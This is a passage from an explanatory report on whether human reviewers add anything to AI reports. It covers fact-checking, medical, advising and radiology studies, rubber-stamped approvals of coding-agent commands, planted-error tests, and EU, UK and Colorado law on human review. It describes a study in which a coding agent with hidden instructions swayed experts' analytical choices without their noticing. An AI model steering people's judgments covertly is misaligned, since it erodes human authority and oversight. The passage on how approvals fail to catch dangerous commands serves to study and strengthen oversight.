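Her judgment is informative, because the statements she calls true are true more often than the ones she calls false. But "true" is the better answer in both rows. If she overrules the AI whenever she disagrees, she corrects 12 of its mistakes and makes 32 new ones, so the number of right answers falls from 80 to 60. On statements where the AI gives a probability of 50%, the same skill would raise the number of right answers from 50 to 60. A person with useful information can therefore make the joint result worse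 by acting on it in the wrong cases.

The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, so its finding that people added almost nothing to confident reports applies to a decision threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 80%, the person in the example would be useful, because the statements in the first row should pass and those in the second should not.

The participants overruled confident reports too often mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. They remained overconfident even though they learned the right answer after every statement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that eliminating this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI's report would have raised it by only 0.1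 points.

The statistical model used probabilities people gave after seeing the AI's report, which can conceal what they knew beforehand. Because the model also had the report, it could partly separate people's own judgment from the AI's influence, but it couldn't account for what they would have learned from research they skipped because the AI seemed sure. When the report was above 75%, people who saw it spent about seven seconds less on the statement than people who didn't. The researchers estimate that skipping research reduced the accuracy of people's own judgment only slightly, by about 3 percentage points where the report was below 25% and hardly at all elsewhere.

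### The projection for a newer model

GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which they allowed to search the web. They collected its reports on 5,000 of the statements and combined them with what they had learned about people in the first stage. The results for both models are projections for those 5,000 statements, so the GPT-4o figures differ a little from the experiment's:

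| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the report | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Gain from selective automation over the AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

(The researchers worked out the gains before rounding.)

People would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but for most of those the AI's report is close to 33% or 69%, where people barely beat the AI. Letting people decide every statement would have raised accuracy slightly with GPT-4o, but with the newer model it would lower accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

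No one in this experiment has judged statements with GPT-5.6 Sol's reports, so the projection assumes that people who see a given report, such as 50%, are right equally often whichever AI produced it. This is doubtful because the participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which was probably a large part of their advantage on the statements it was unsure about. A statement that GPT-5.6 Sol still rates at 50% after a search is likely to be hard for a person with a search engine too, in which case even the projected 0.4 points is too high.

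Errors in the answer key make the comparison even less certain. When the researchers reviewed 50 random statements, they disagreed with the official label on three and found too little information to settle another three. They also checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, about 8 of the model's 13.6 percentage points of error come from faulty labels, and its real error rate is nearer 5%. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 cases, but a model with so low an error rate leaves reviewers few mistakes to correct.

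### Emergency physicians

Emergency room physicians can find out things that no search engine can. Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 patients to test whether this matters. The patients had arrived at one of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract, and a physician had to decide whether to admit each one or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that runs from 0 to 23, helps with this decision. It uses nine facts, including blood pressure, hemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted.

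In hindsight, about 42% of the patients needed to be in the hospital, meaning that they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. The physicians' decisions compare with simple rules based on the score as follows:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
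|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians' accuracy is much lower than the last rule's, but that rule sends home more than a quarter of the patients who need to be admitted, a mistake physicians were clearly trying to avoid. Even so, admitting everyone with a score above 1 is almost as safe as the physicians' decisions and avoids more unnecessary stays.

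The researchers applied their matching test to see whether physicians could tell apart patients whom the score could not distinguish. They found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. Only 44 of those pairs were informative, meaning that the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes. The physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. When the researchers used all 1,808 possible pairs, some of them only approximate matches, the physicians had admitted the right patient in 66 of 70 informative pairs. Both results have p-values below 0.001.

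A split of 42 to 2 is strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained information the score lacked. The test doesn't show how useful that information was, and the physicians rarely treated matched patients differently.

Some of the apparent skill may also come from how the study defined need. A patient who goes home can't receive urgent treatment in the hospital, so unless they come back or die, the record will show that they didn't need a bed, which favors the physicians. The researchers point out that a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and they counted patients who returned, but this only reduces the problem.

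The score is also a weak baseline. For example, it doesn't include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A physician can ask about them, and may have to, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have no record of taking them. An AI that read the full medical record and a transcript of the conversation would be a much stronger baseline.

### College advisers

Schechtman and colleagues studied college advisers at Georgia State University who took part in a trial that combined software alerts about struggling students with frequent meetings. Students in the program had grade averages 0.16 points higher after four years than students with ordinary advising, and their graduation rate after six years was 7% higher. Ten other institutions ran the same trial without a significant benefit.

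To see whether the advisers' own knowledge played a part, the researchers analyzed 3,507 meetings with 424 students. The advisers had recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a student's schedule or recommending career counseling. The researchers matched students with similar backgrounds and tested whether getting each kind of help went with different results. After a correction for the number of tests, five kinds did:

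| Help given | Students who received it were |
|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | More likely to get high grades that term |
| Recommending a schedule | More likely to enroll the next term |
| Asking the student to make an appointment | Less likely to get high grades that term |
| Correcting a schedule | Less likely to get high grades that term |
| Discussing problems with progress | Less likely to get high grades that term |

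The last three don't necessarily mean the help did harm, because advisers may have given it to students they could see were in trouble. The five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded pieces of help, and the researchers conclude that advisers may have targeted about two-thirds of their help using knowledge an algorithm didn't have. That estimate is generous because it includes every piece of help of those five kinds.

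This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about physicians. All five p-values lie between 0.04 and 0.05. Help in the first year didn't predict results after four years. Some of the links have ordinary explanations. For example, a student who asks for next term's schedule is probably planning to come back.

The most serious weakness is that the researchers matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as high-school grades, and not on their college grades since then. An adviser who looked up last term's results and discussed problems with progress would seem to have special knowledge, although any algorithm with access to those grades could use the same information.

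The advisers' notes are better evidence that some of their knowledge was private. They mention personal circumstances, career plans and money troubles. In one example based on a real case, a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser found courses that suited the student's interests and met in classrooms close together. The student did well that term. Grades and test scores alone would not have led an algorithm to suggest that schedule.

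### Older evidence and what has changed

Discussions of human review often start with two older studies. The first is a radiology experiment that appeared as a working paper in 2023, with its latest results in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read 324 historical chest X-ray cases with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI, a model from 2019, had only the image.

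The AI ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUROC of 0.85. An ideal combination of its report with the judgment of a radiologist who had the clinical history would have reached an AUROC of 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add even though most were less accurate than the AI. But seeing the AI's report didn't improve their assessments on average. It improved them when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when the AI was unsure.

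The researchers traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its face value, and treated it as independent of their own reading of the same image, so they counted some evidence twice. The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help.

The fact-checking experiment, which shares two authors with the radiology study, found a different pattern. Using the same kind of equation, the researchers found that fact-checkers gave the AI's report 0.8 times its proper weight and their own judgment 1.6 times. Both groups gave themselves too much weight relative to the AI, but the radiologists did so by discounting the AI and the fact-checkers by overrating themselves. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice,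 whereas amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. Showing fact-checkers an uncertain report also did them no harm. Whether to show people the AI's number therefore seems to depend on who they are, and the radiology result isn't a general reason to hide it.

Having the clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the reference answers. Those answers were the average opinion of five specialists who had read the same histories, so some of the improvement may reflect the shared information rather than greater accuracy.

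*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that, outside experiments, radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the positive findings and 97.2% of the negative findings from an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists didn't approve everything, but these figures, like override rates, can't show whether they were right when they disagreed.

The second older study, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to the summary in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), combining the two helped more when the people were better than the AI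 on their own, and often did harm when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments used AI from before the current generation of language models. The same three researchers have since built a version of their analysis that AI agents update automatically. It covers only generative AI, and almost all of its studies are new. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report much the same pattern with better AI. People with an AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, or 0.20 lower without the outliers.

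A negative average doesn't show that people had nothing to contribute, because they may have had useful information and combined it badly. The average also hides very large differences between experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured the AI alone, so most research on people working with AI doesn't show whether the people improved on the AI.

Two later findings suggest that the way people and AI work together matters. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, which fits the success of selective automation in the fact-checking experiment. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the data from the 2024 study. When people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on the right answers, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, while explanations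 without feedback were associated with worse results. Both findings come from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, so neither establishes a cause. The fact-checkers received feedback without explanations and still overruled confident reports.

### What the people could see

These studies used different measures, so their results don't form a ranking, but it is possible to compare what people could see that the AI could not:

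| Setting | What the AI or score had | What people had besides | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking with GPT-4o | What the model had learned in training | Web search | 1.6 points of accuracy, all on uncertain statements |
| Fact-checking with GPT-5.6 Sol | Training and web search | Little that is obvious | 0.4 points (projected) |
| Emergency room | Nine facts about the patient | The patient in person and the rest of the record | The right choice in 42 of 44 informative pairs |
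| College advising | Records from enrollment | Conversations and recent grades | Five of 20 kinds of help predicted results |
| Chest X-rays | The image | Clinical history | AUROC of 0.88 against 0.85 if ideally combined, but no average gain from showing radiologists the AI's report |

The evidence that reviewers add something is strongest for the emergency physicians, but they were also compared with the algorithm that had the least information. They were experienced professionals, while the fact-checkers were members of the public. Either difference could explain the result, so the comparison doesn't show that physicians will always add to an AI, or that a professional fact-checker with good sources would add nothing.

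Some of the information people had was already in writing, such as web pages, recent grades and clinical histories, but nobody had supplied it to the AI. The radiology researchers explain that privacy rules make clinical histories hard to assemble for training. People can lose this kind of advantage with the next version of the software, as the fact-checkers may have when the AI gained web search. Other information wasn't recorded until someone asked for it, such as which medicines a patient was taking or why a student couldn't get across campus between classes.

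## What to do when the reviewer adds nothing: rubber-stamping and its alternatives

A company that finds its reviewer adds nothing to the AI's report has often suspected this already, because she approves nearly everything. Before changing anything, the company needs to find out whether she is right to defer or has stopped checking, which it can't tell from the log.

### Two reasons for approving everything

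Suppose the company should block a software change only if its chance of harm is above 10%, and consider the 6,000 changes to which the AI gives a 1% chance. One reviewer reads them all and approves every one, having found nothing that would multiply the odds of harm by 11, the increase needed to reach 10%. Another approves them all without opening a file. Both reviewers' logs show 6,000 approvals and 60 failures. The second reviewer is rubber-stamping, which means approving without any scrutiny that could have changed the decision.

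If the first reviewer is as careful as she seems, the company loses nothing by dropping her review. The second reviewer might catch something if she looked, so her record doesn't show what a review could achieve. The best way to tell which kind of reviewer a company has is to compare her approvals with the unaided judgments she gave when the company measured her. If she judged carefully then and still had nothing to add, she is right to defer now. If her unaided judgments should have changed some decisions but she now approves everything, the company isn't using what she knows.

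Planted errors are a more direct test of attention. The company slips in a change with a known fault and sees whether the reviewer rejects it. The fault has to be one she could find with the material she has. The company must also count how often she rejects ordinary changes, since someone who rejects a tenth of everything at random will catch a tenth of the planted errors.

Review time is informative mainly for how it varies between cases. Four seconds is enough to check a corrected typo, but spending four seconds on every change, including a rewrite of the payment system, suggests that nobody is reading. Logged time can also overstate attention, because a file may stay open while the reviewer is away.

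A company can also check whether a reviewer approves less often when the AI is wrong. The reviewer measured earlier, before she saw the report, approved 85% of the safe changes but only 60% of the harmful ones, though the AI had given them all the same probability. A difference like that is good evidence that a reviewer knows something the AI missed. If there is no difference, she may have been inattentive, or she may have read every line and found nothing to add. This test alone can't distinguish the two.

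### What people approve in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, but 97% would also be about right if 97% of the commands were harmless, and most of them probably are. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, though they can reject a safe plan simply because it isn't what they wanted.

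Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

We can turn this into a likelihood ratio if we assume that the testers refused ordinary commands about as often as real users do, which is 3% of the time. The testers then approve 86.4% of dangerous commands and 97% of ordinary ones, so an approval multiplies the odds of danger by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89. A command with a 1% chance of being dangerous still has about a 0.9% chance after a person approves it. A refusal is much more informative because it multiplies the odds by about 4.5, but refusals are rare.

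The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers weren't protecting their own files, which may have made them careless. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

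Auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with an automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had refused 6 of the 116 it let through. Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic, which has a product to promote, doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this test. That figure matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100%.

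Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI graded the harm, and the groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their mode.

Constant permission requests also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

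Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, expects anyone who must repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. Hembree (2026) reports his argument in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* and points out that Amazon sells AI agents, which customers can run on a much larger scale if nobody has to approve each step.

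Some reviewers use AI to do their reviews. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A reviewer who does this could still leave a convincing log, with thoughtful comments and a plausible number of rejections.

### The argument for removing the approval

If the reviewer approves every change regardless of its content, the same changes go live with or without her. Any drawback of requiring her approval is then a reason to remove the requirement, unless it serves a purpose other than improving decisions.

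The most obvious drawback of reviewing the 6,000 low-risk changes is delay. The changes wait in a queue, and some will be security fixes, which are risky to delay. At 15 minutes each, the reviews also take 1,500 hours.

False assurance may be worse. Suppose 5% of an AI agent's changes are harmful, and a manager lets the agent work on live systems because she assumes reviewers will catch four out of five harmful changes. She expects 1% of reviewed changes to be harmful and still get through. If the reviewers catch only 13.6% of the harmful ones, the true figure is 4.3%. She might have refused to use the agent, or paid for better tests, if she had known how few harmful changes the reviewers would catch.

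More approvals don't necessarily help. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) summarizes an essay by the management scholar Nicolai Foss, who distinguishes multiple approvals from multiple independent evaluations. If three departments recommend the same investment after consulting the same AI, they may all be repeating one opinion.

The approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator takes the blame for a technological system's failure and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the impact of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in a confusing situation that automation had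 given them little practice in handling. In her account, the pilots took much of the blame for a failure that the design of the whole system helped cause.

A software reviewer is in a similar position if she approves a change that the AI gave a 1% chance of failing, and it brings down the payment system. Her name is on the approval, though nothing she could see would have justified blocking the change. If she ignored private evidence, or didn't inspect the change when that was her job, she deserves some blame. But if the company gave her 200 changes a day to approve, it should share that blame.

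### Which reasons for keeping a person need one on every case

Human review has purposes besides accuracy, and a reviewer who adds nothing to a prediction may still serve them. But most of these purposes don't require her to approve every case.

**Authority over values.** People have to decide how much harm is worth risking, but they can usually do this in advance by setting a threshold. They need to look at a particular case only when it raises a choice that nobody could have specified beforehand, as a software plan often does. The reviewer's own view should count in those cases, and it can't if she simply adopts the AI's.

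There is now some evidence on how often that happens. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. To test it, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) asked 50 people experienced in causal analysis to work with Claude Code on data about a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advisory program for farms. The participants had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. Unknown to them, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and the agent made an honest case for that option.

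The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. If the coin had landed the other way, at least 72% of these decisions would have changed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, also reports that when participants had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched sides 60% of the time. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Afterwards, 77% of the participants repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

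The study doesn't show that the participants were wrong to defer, because both options were reasonable and the agent may have argued well. The agent also had hidden instructions to take a side, and the effect on the final recommendation was smaller (17 percentage points) and could have been due to chance. But an agent without such instructions also favors certain options. Heil reports that it made the same combination of choices in 91% of 123 trial runs. A company that keeps a reviewer so that a person makes the judgment calls should therefore check that she is making them. Looking for mistakes won't show whether she is, because both options are reasonable.

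Someone should be accountable for what an AI does, but that person needn't have approved each action. At Amazon, according to Brandwine, every agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If Brandwine's agent writes a script that causes an outage, he is responsible, whether or not he read the script. The manager who chose the AI, set its threshold and could have withdrawn it can usually answer for a failure better than a reviewer who saw one case for half a minute.

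**A right to be heard.** Someone who is refused a loan may want to explain why the decision is wrong. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people need to be able to find out the grounds for the decision and challenge them, as well as being invited to appeal. This requires a human reviewer for everyone who objects, but not for the applicants who got their loans. An appeal may also bring in private evidence, such as the applicant's knowledge that the debt on her file belongs to somebody with the same name.

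A company needs someone who is able and authorized to switch the AI off, and who is available quickly. That person can watch the overall results rather than every case, as long as the company can undo the first few mistakes. If a single action could do permanent damage, the check has to come before the action. This is probably the best argument for having a person review every case, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. But the reviewer has to be able to recognize a dangerous action and be willing to look for it.

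**Detecting drift.** An AI that was calibrated last year may not be now. A reviewer who approves everything won't notice the drift, but checking a random sample can reveal it. Suppose engineers investigate 300 randomly chosen changes from the 1% row every quarter. They should find about three harmful ones if the AI is still calibrated, or about nine if the true rate has tripled. If the company raises the alarm at eight or more, it will have a false alarm about once in a hundred quarters and has about a two-in-three chance of catching a tripling in the first quarter.

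Foss also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation takes away routine work but leaves people responsible for unusual cases, while weakening the experience they need to handle them. Approving an AI's finished work gives reviewers little practice. They would learn more by judging a sample of cases before seeing the report, and the company could use those judgments to measure the reviewers' performance.

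### What the law requires

A software change isn't a decision about a person, so the rules below probably don't require anyone to review the changes in the example. The rules matter to a company that uses an AI to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

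Neither article generally requires a person to approve every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exemptions for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that an amendment postponed the sections of the Act that contain them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2027 or 2028 for the high-risk rules as a whole.

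The Act also leaves companies a lot of discretion. Yorke analyzed 37 UK and EU documents and found that both sets call for testing and human oversight, but don't consistently call for organizations to report how they decide which outputs go to a reviewer. McClune complains that nobody explains how to meet or enforce the requirement for a competent person with authority.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

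Adding a nominal reviewer doesn't exempt a company from Article 22. Under the guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if the person involved has no actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a report much like the ones discussed here. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay. The court held that producing this figure is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

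The better an AI's reports are, therefore, the more strongly a sensible loan officer will draw on them, and the more likely the report is to count legally as the decision. A loan officer who is right to defer every time probably gives the bank no more protection from Article 22 than one who never reads the file.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 and defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Such decisions are now lawful in more cases, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records, but people must be able to contest them and obtain human intervention. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects reviewers to be active, weigh the AI's recommendation along with other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

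Colorado's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as new rules in California, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The law covers AI that materially influences an important decision about someone. The law firm Davis Polk explains that this means the AI's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill, people have a right to ask for meaningful human review after an adverse outcome.

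The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provisions. If an AI scores or ranks a job applicant and the employer sees the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" besides the AI's output, with enough time, expertise and authority. A manager who has interviewed the candidates and read their work can probably show this, but one who takes the top name on a ranked list can't.

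Evidence that the employer has decided against the AI's output also helps. Counting this evidence seems a mistake, or at least easy to abuse, since an employer could produce it by overruling the AI at random. The requirement for other information is better because it is closer to a requirement for private evidence, but a manager could still meet it by carefully reading a résumé that the AI has already read.

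An applicant who asks for a human review must get it within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" with the review. The reviewer may therefore be less accurate on average than the AI was, and the review will be most useful when the applicant supplies something new. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the proposed rules also called for an independent reviewer who, where feasible, was neither the original decision maker nor that person's subordinate. Staney cautions that the adopted rules aren't final, and that a court has paused enforcement while it considers a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI.

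| | A person on every case? | Independent judgment? | An effect on decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, except for remote biometric matches | Overseers must be able to guard against over-reliance | Overseers must be able to override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if no exception applies | The reviewer should consider all the relevant data | Yes, or the decision counts as automated |
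| UK law and guidance | Usually not, if people can obtain human intervention | The reviewer should weigh other factors | Yes, or the decision counts as automated |
| Colorado | No, but on request after an adverse outcome | Needed to rebut the presumption of influence | Overruling the AI helps with the rebuttal |

### Choosing a replacement

**Open automation with sampled audits** suits a company whose AI is calibrated at the level that matters, whose reviewers have nothing to add even when they try, and whose mistakes are easy to undo. "Open" means the company tells everyone concerned that a person does not check every case. The company should use some of the time it saves to thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases.

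If the company is unsure, it can first drop the approval for a random half of the low-risk changes. With 3,000 changes in each half and a 1% failure rate, it should see about 30 failures in each if the approval does nothing. A gap of less than about 15 could easily be chance, so the trial will detect only a reviewer who prevents many failures.

**Review of selected cases** makes more sense when reviewers add something at some of the AI's confidence levels, as the fact-checkers did on statements the AI was unsure about. It also limits the number of requests, which should help reviewers stay attentive. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But nobody reviews the cases where the AI is confident and wrong, so this option also needs sampled audits.

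**A reviewer with new evidence** is the best choice when somebody could, with reasonable effort, find out something the AI doesn't know. Ines's trial run could change the decision, whereas a second reading of the same code rarely would. She needs time and access for such runs, so the company may be able to arrange them for only a few hundred changes out of 10,000. If she has the same kind of evidence for every change, it would take less work to give it to the AI.

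**No deployment** is right when the AI makes too many serious mistakes and nobody can catch them. Reviewers can fail to improve a bad AI's report just as they can fail to improve a good one's, so their failure is no evidence that the report is good enough. Companies sometimes justify using an unproven AI by promising that a person will approve everything it does. If the reviewers then miss most of the planted errors, that justification fails, and the AI must stay switched off unless it is safe enough without them.

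## Designing review so that people contribute their own evidence

A company that wants its reviewers to add something to the AI's report should first decide where they will get their own evidence. If a reviewer only reads the file the AI has already read, more time and a better review form may make her opinion more careful without changing the answer.

### Choosing what the reviewer should find out

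*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models what each party knows as a set of clues, some of which both may have. Suppose the AI has eight equally useful clues about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and gets 80% of such questions right. A reviewer with four clues of the same kind would get 72% right alone. By the paper's formulas, perfectly combining their judgments would give 85% accuracy if all four of her clues are new to the AI, but still only 80% if the AI already has them.

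New clues are also easier to use. A reviewer who has them can correctly treat the AI's evidence as independent of hers and add the two together. If she did this with the overlapping clues, she would count four of them twice, and the result would be 79%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

The sources of new evidence depend on the work. A loan officer can phone the applicant, and an insurer can send someone to look at the roof. The clinical review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises doctors to check an AI's output against their own examination of the patient. A software reviewer can run the change on a copy of the live system, or ask the people whose systems it affects what work they have planned for tonight.

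To choose between these checks, the company can ask which findings from each would change its decision. Suppose the AI gives a change a 20% chance of harm, and the payoffs are the ones used earlier: approving a harmless change gains 3, approving a harmful one loses 7, and blocking a change gains and loses nothing. With these payoffs, the company should block any change with more than a 30% chance of harm, so it would normally approve this one. A check is therefore useful only if its result could raise the estimated chance of harm from 20% to more than 30%, which means multiplying the odds of harm by more than about 1.7.

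| Check | Worrying result | How often, in harmful and harmless changes | Chance of harm after that result | Gain per change checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run on a copy of the system | The run fails | 60% and 10% | 60% | 0.6 | 2 hours |
| Call to the database team | They are moving the database tonight | 30% and 10% | 43% | 0.18 | 5 minutes |
| Asking the author about the change | The author has doubts | 10% and 8% | 24% | 0 | 2 minutes |

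Of 1,000 such changes, the trial run fails for 120 harmful ones and 80 harmless ones. Blocking those 200 avoids 120 losses of 7 and gives up 80 gains of 3, a net gain of 600, or 0.6 per change. The call gains less than a third as much per change, but it is so quick that an hour of calls gains about seven times as much as an hour of trial runs. The author's doubts are evidence, but at this threshold they never affect whether one of these changes is blocked, so there is no reason to ask for them.

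A company that is just starting won't have these percentages. Experienced reviewers can guess them, and the company can replace the guesses with counts once it has a few hundred results.

Local knowledge is harder to plan for. A checklist wouldn't have included the database move, because the person writing it wouldn't have known about the move either. An open question such as "Is anything happening this week that the file doesn't mention?" gives Ines a chance to bring it up. A list of the documents and systems the AI had access to also helps, because it is much easier to notice what is missing from a list than to guess what an AI might not know.

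### Recording the evidence before the AI's answer

The order of work matters because people easily absorb an AI's reasoning. In the farming experiment described earlier, Herdağdelen and colleagues found some experts justified their choices by repeating the agent's arguments almost word for word. If a company asks a reviewer for her evidence after she has seen the AI's answer, she may repeat the AI's evidence instead of giving her own.

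A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Software that has the AI's report picks the check most likely to change the decision. The reviewer gets the case, the check and the list of what the AI had, but not the report.
2. She carries out the check and writes down what she observed.
3. She estimates how often she would expect to observe that among harmful changes, and how often among harmless ones.
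4. The software locks her answers and shows her the report.
5. She may add facts but can't edit what she wrote before.

The choice of check can reveal the AI's report to the reviewer. If only risky changes get a trial run, a reviewer who has to do one knows that the AI rated the change as risky. The company can weaken this signal by also assigning trial runs to some low-risk changes at random.

Here is how Ines might fill in the form for the change that failed its trial run:

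| When | Question | Ines's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | What did you check that isn't in the file? | I ran the change overnight on a copy of the live system. |
| | What did you observe? | The run stopped after 40 minutes because two jobs were writing to the same table. |
| | Of 100 harmful changes, how many would show this? | 60 |
| | Of 100 harmless changes, how many would show this? | 10 |
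| | What did you try to find out but couldn't? | Whether the second job will run tonight. Its owner is on leave. |
| | What would a failure cost? | Customers couldn't pay for up to an hour. |
| After the report (20%) | Did the AI already have any of this? | No. It had the code but not the run. |
| | Do you have any new facts to add? | No. |
| | What do you recommend? | Block until the two jobs can run together. |

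Her two estimates give a likelihood ratio of 6. Neither depends on how common harmful changes are, so a pessimist like Tom has no natural place to enter his 14%. The question about cost also has its own row, because otherwise a reviewer who fears the consequences may exaggerate the evidence. If the AI did have the trial run, whoever combines the evidence with the report can see from the answer to "Did the AI already have any of this?" not to count it twice. Reviewers shouldn't do that calculation by intuition. In data that Kong and colleagues analyzed, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help and gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

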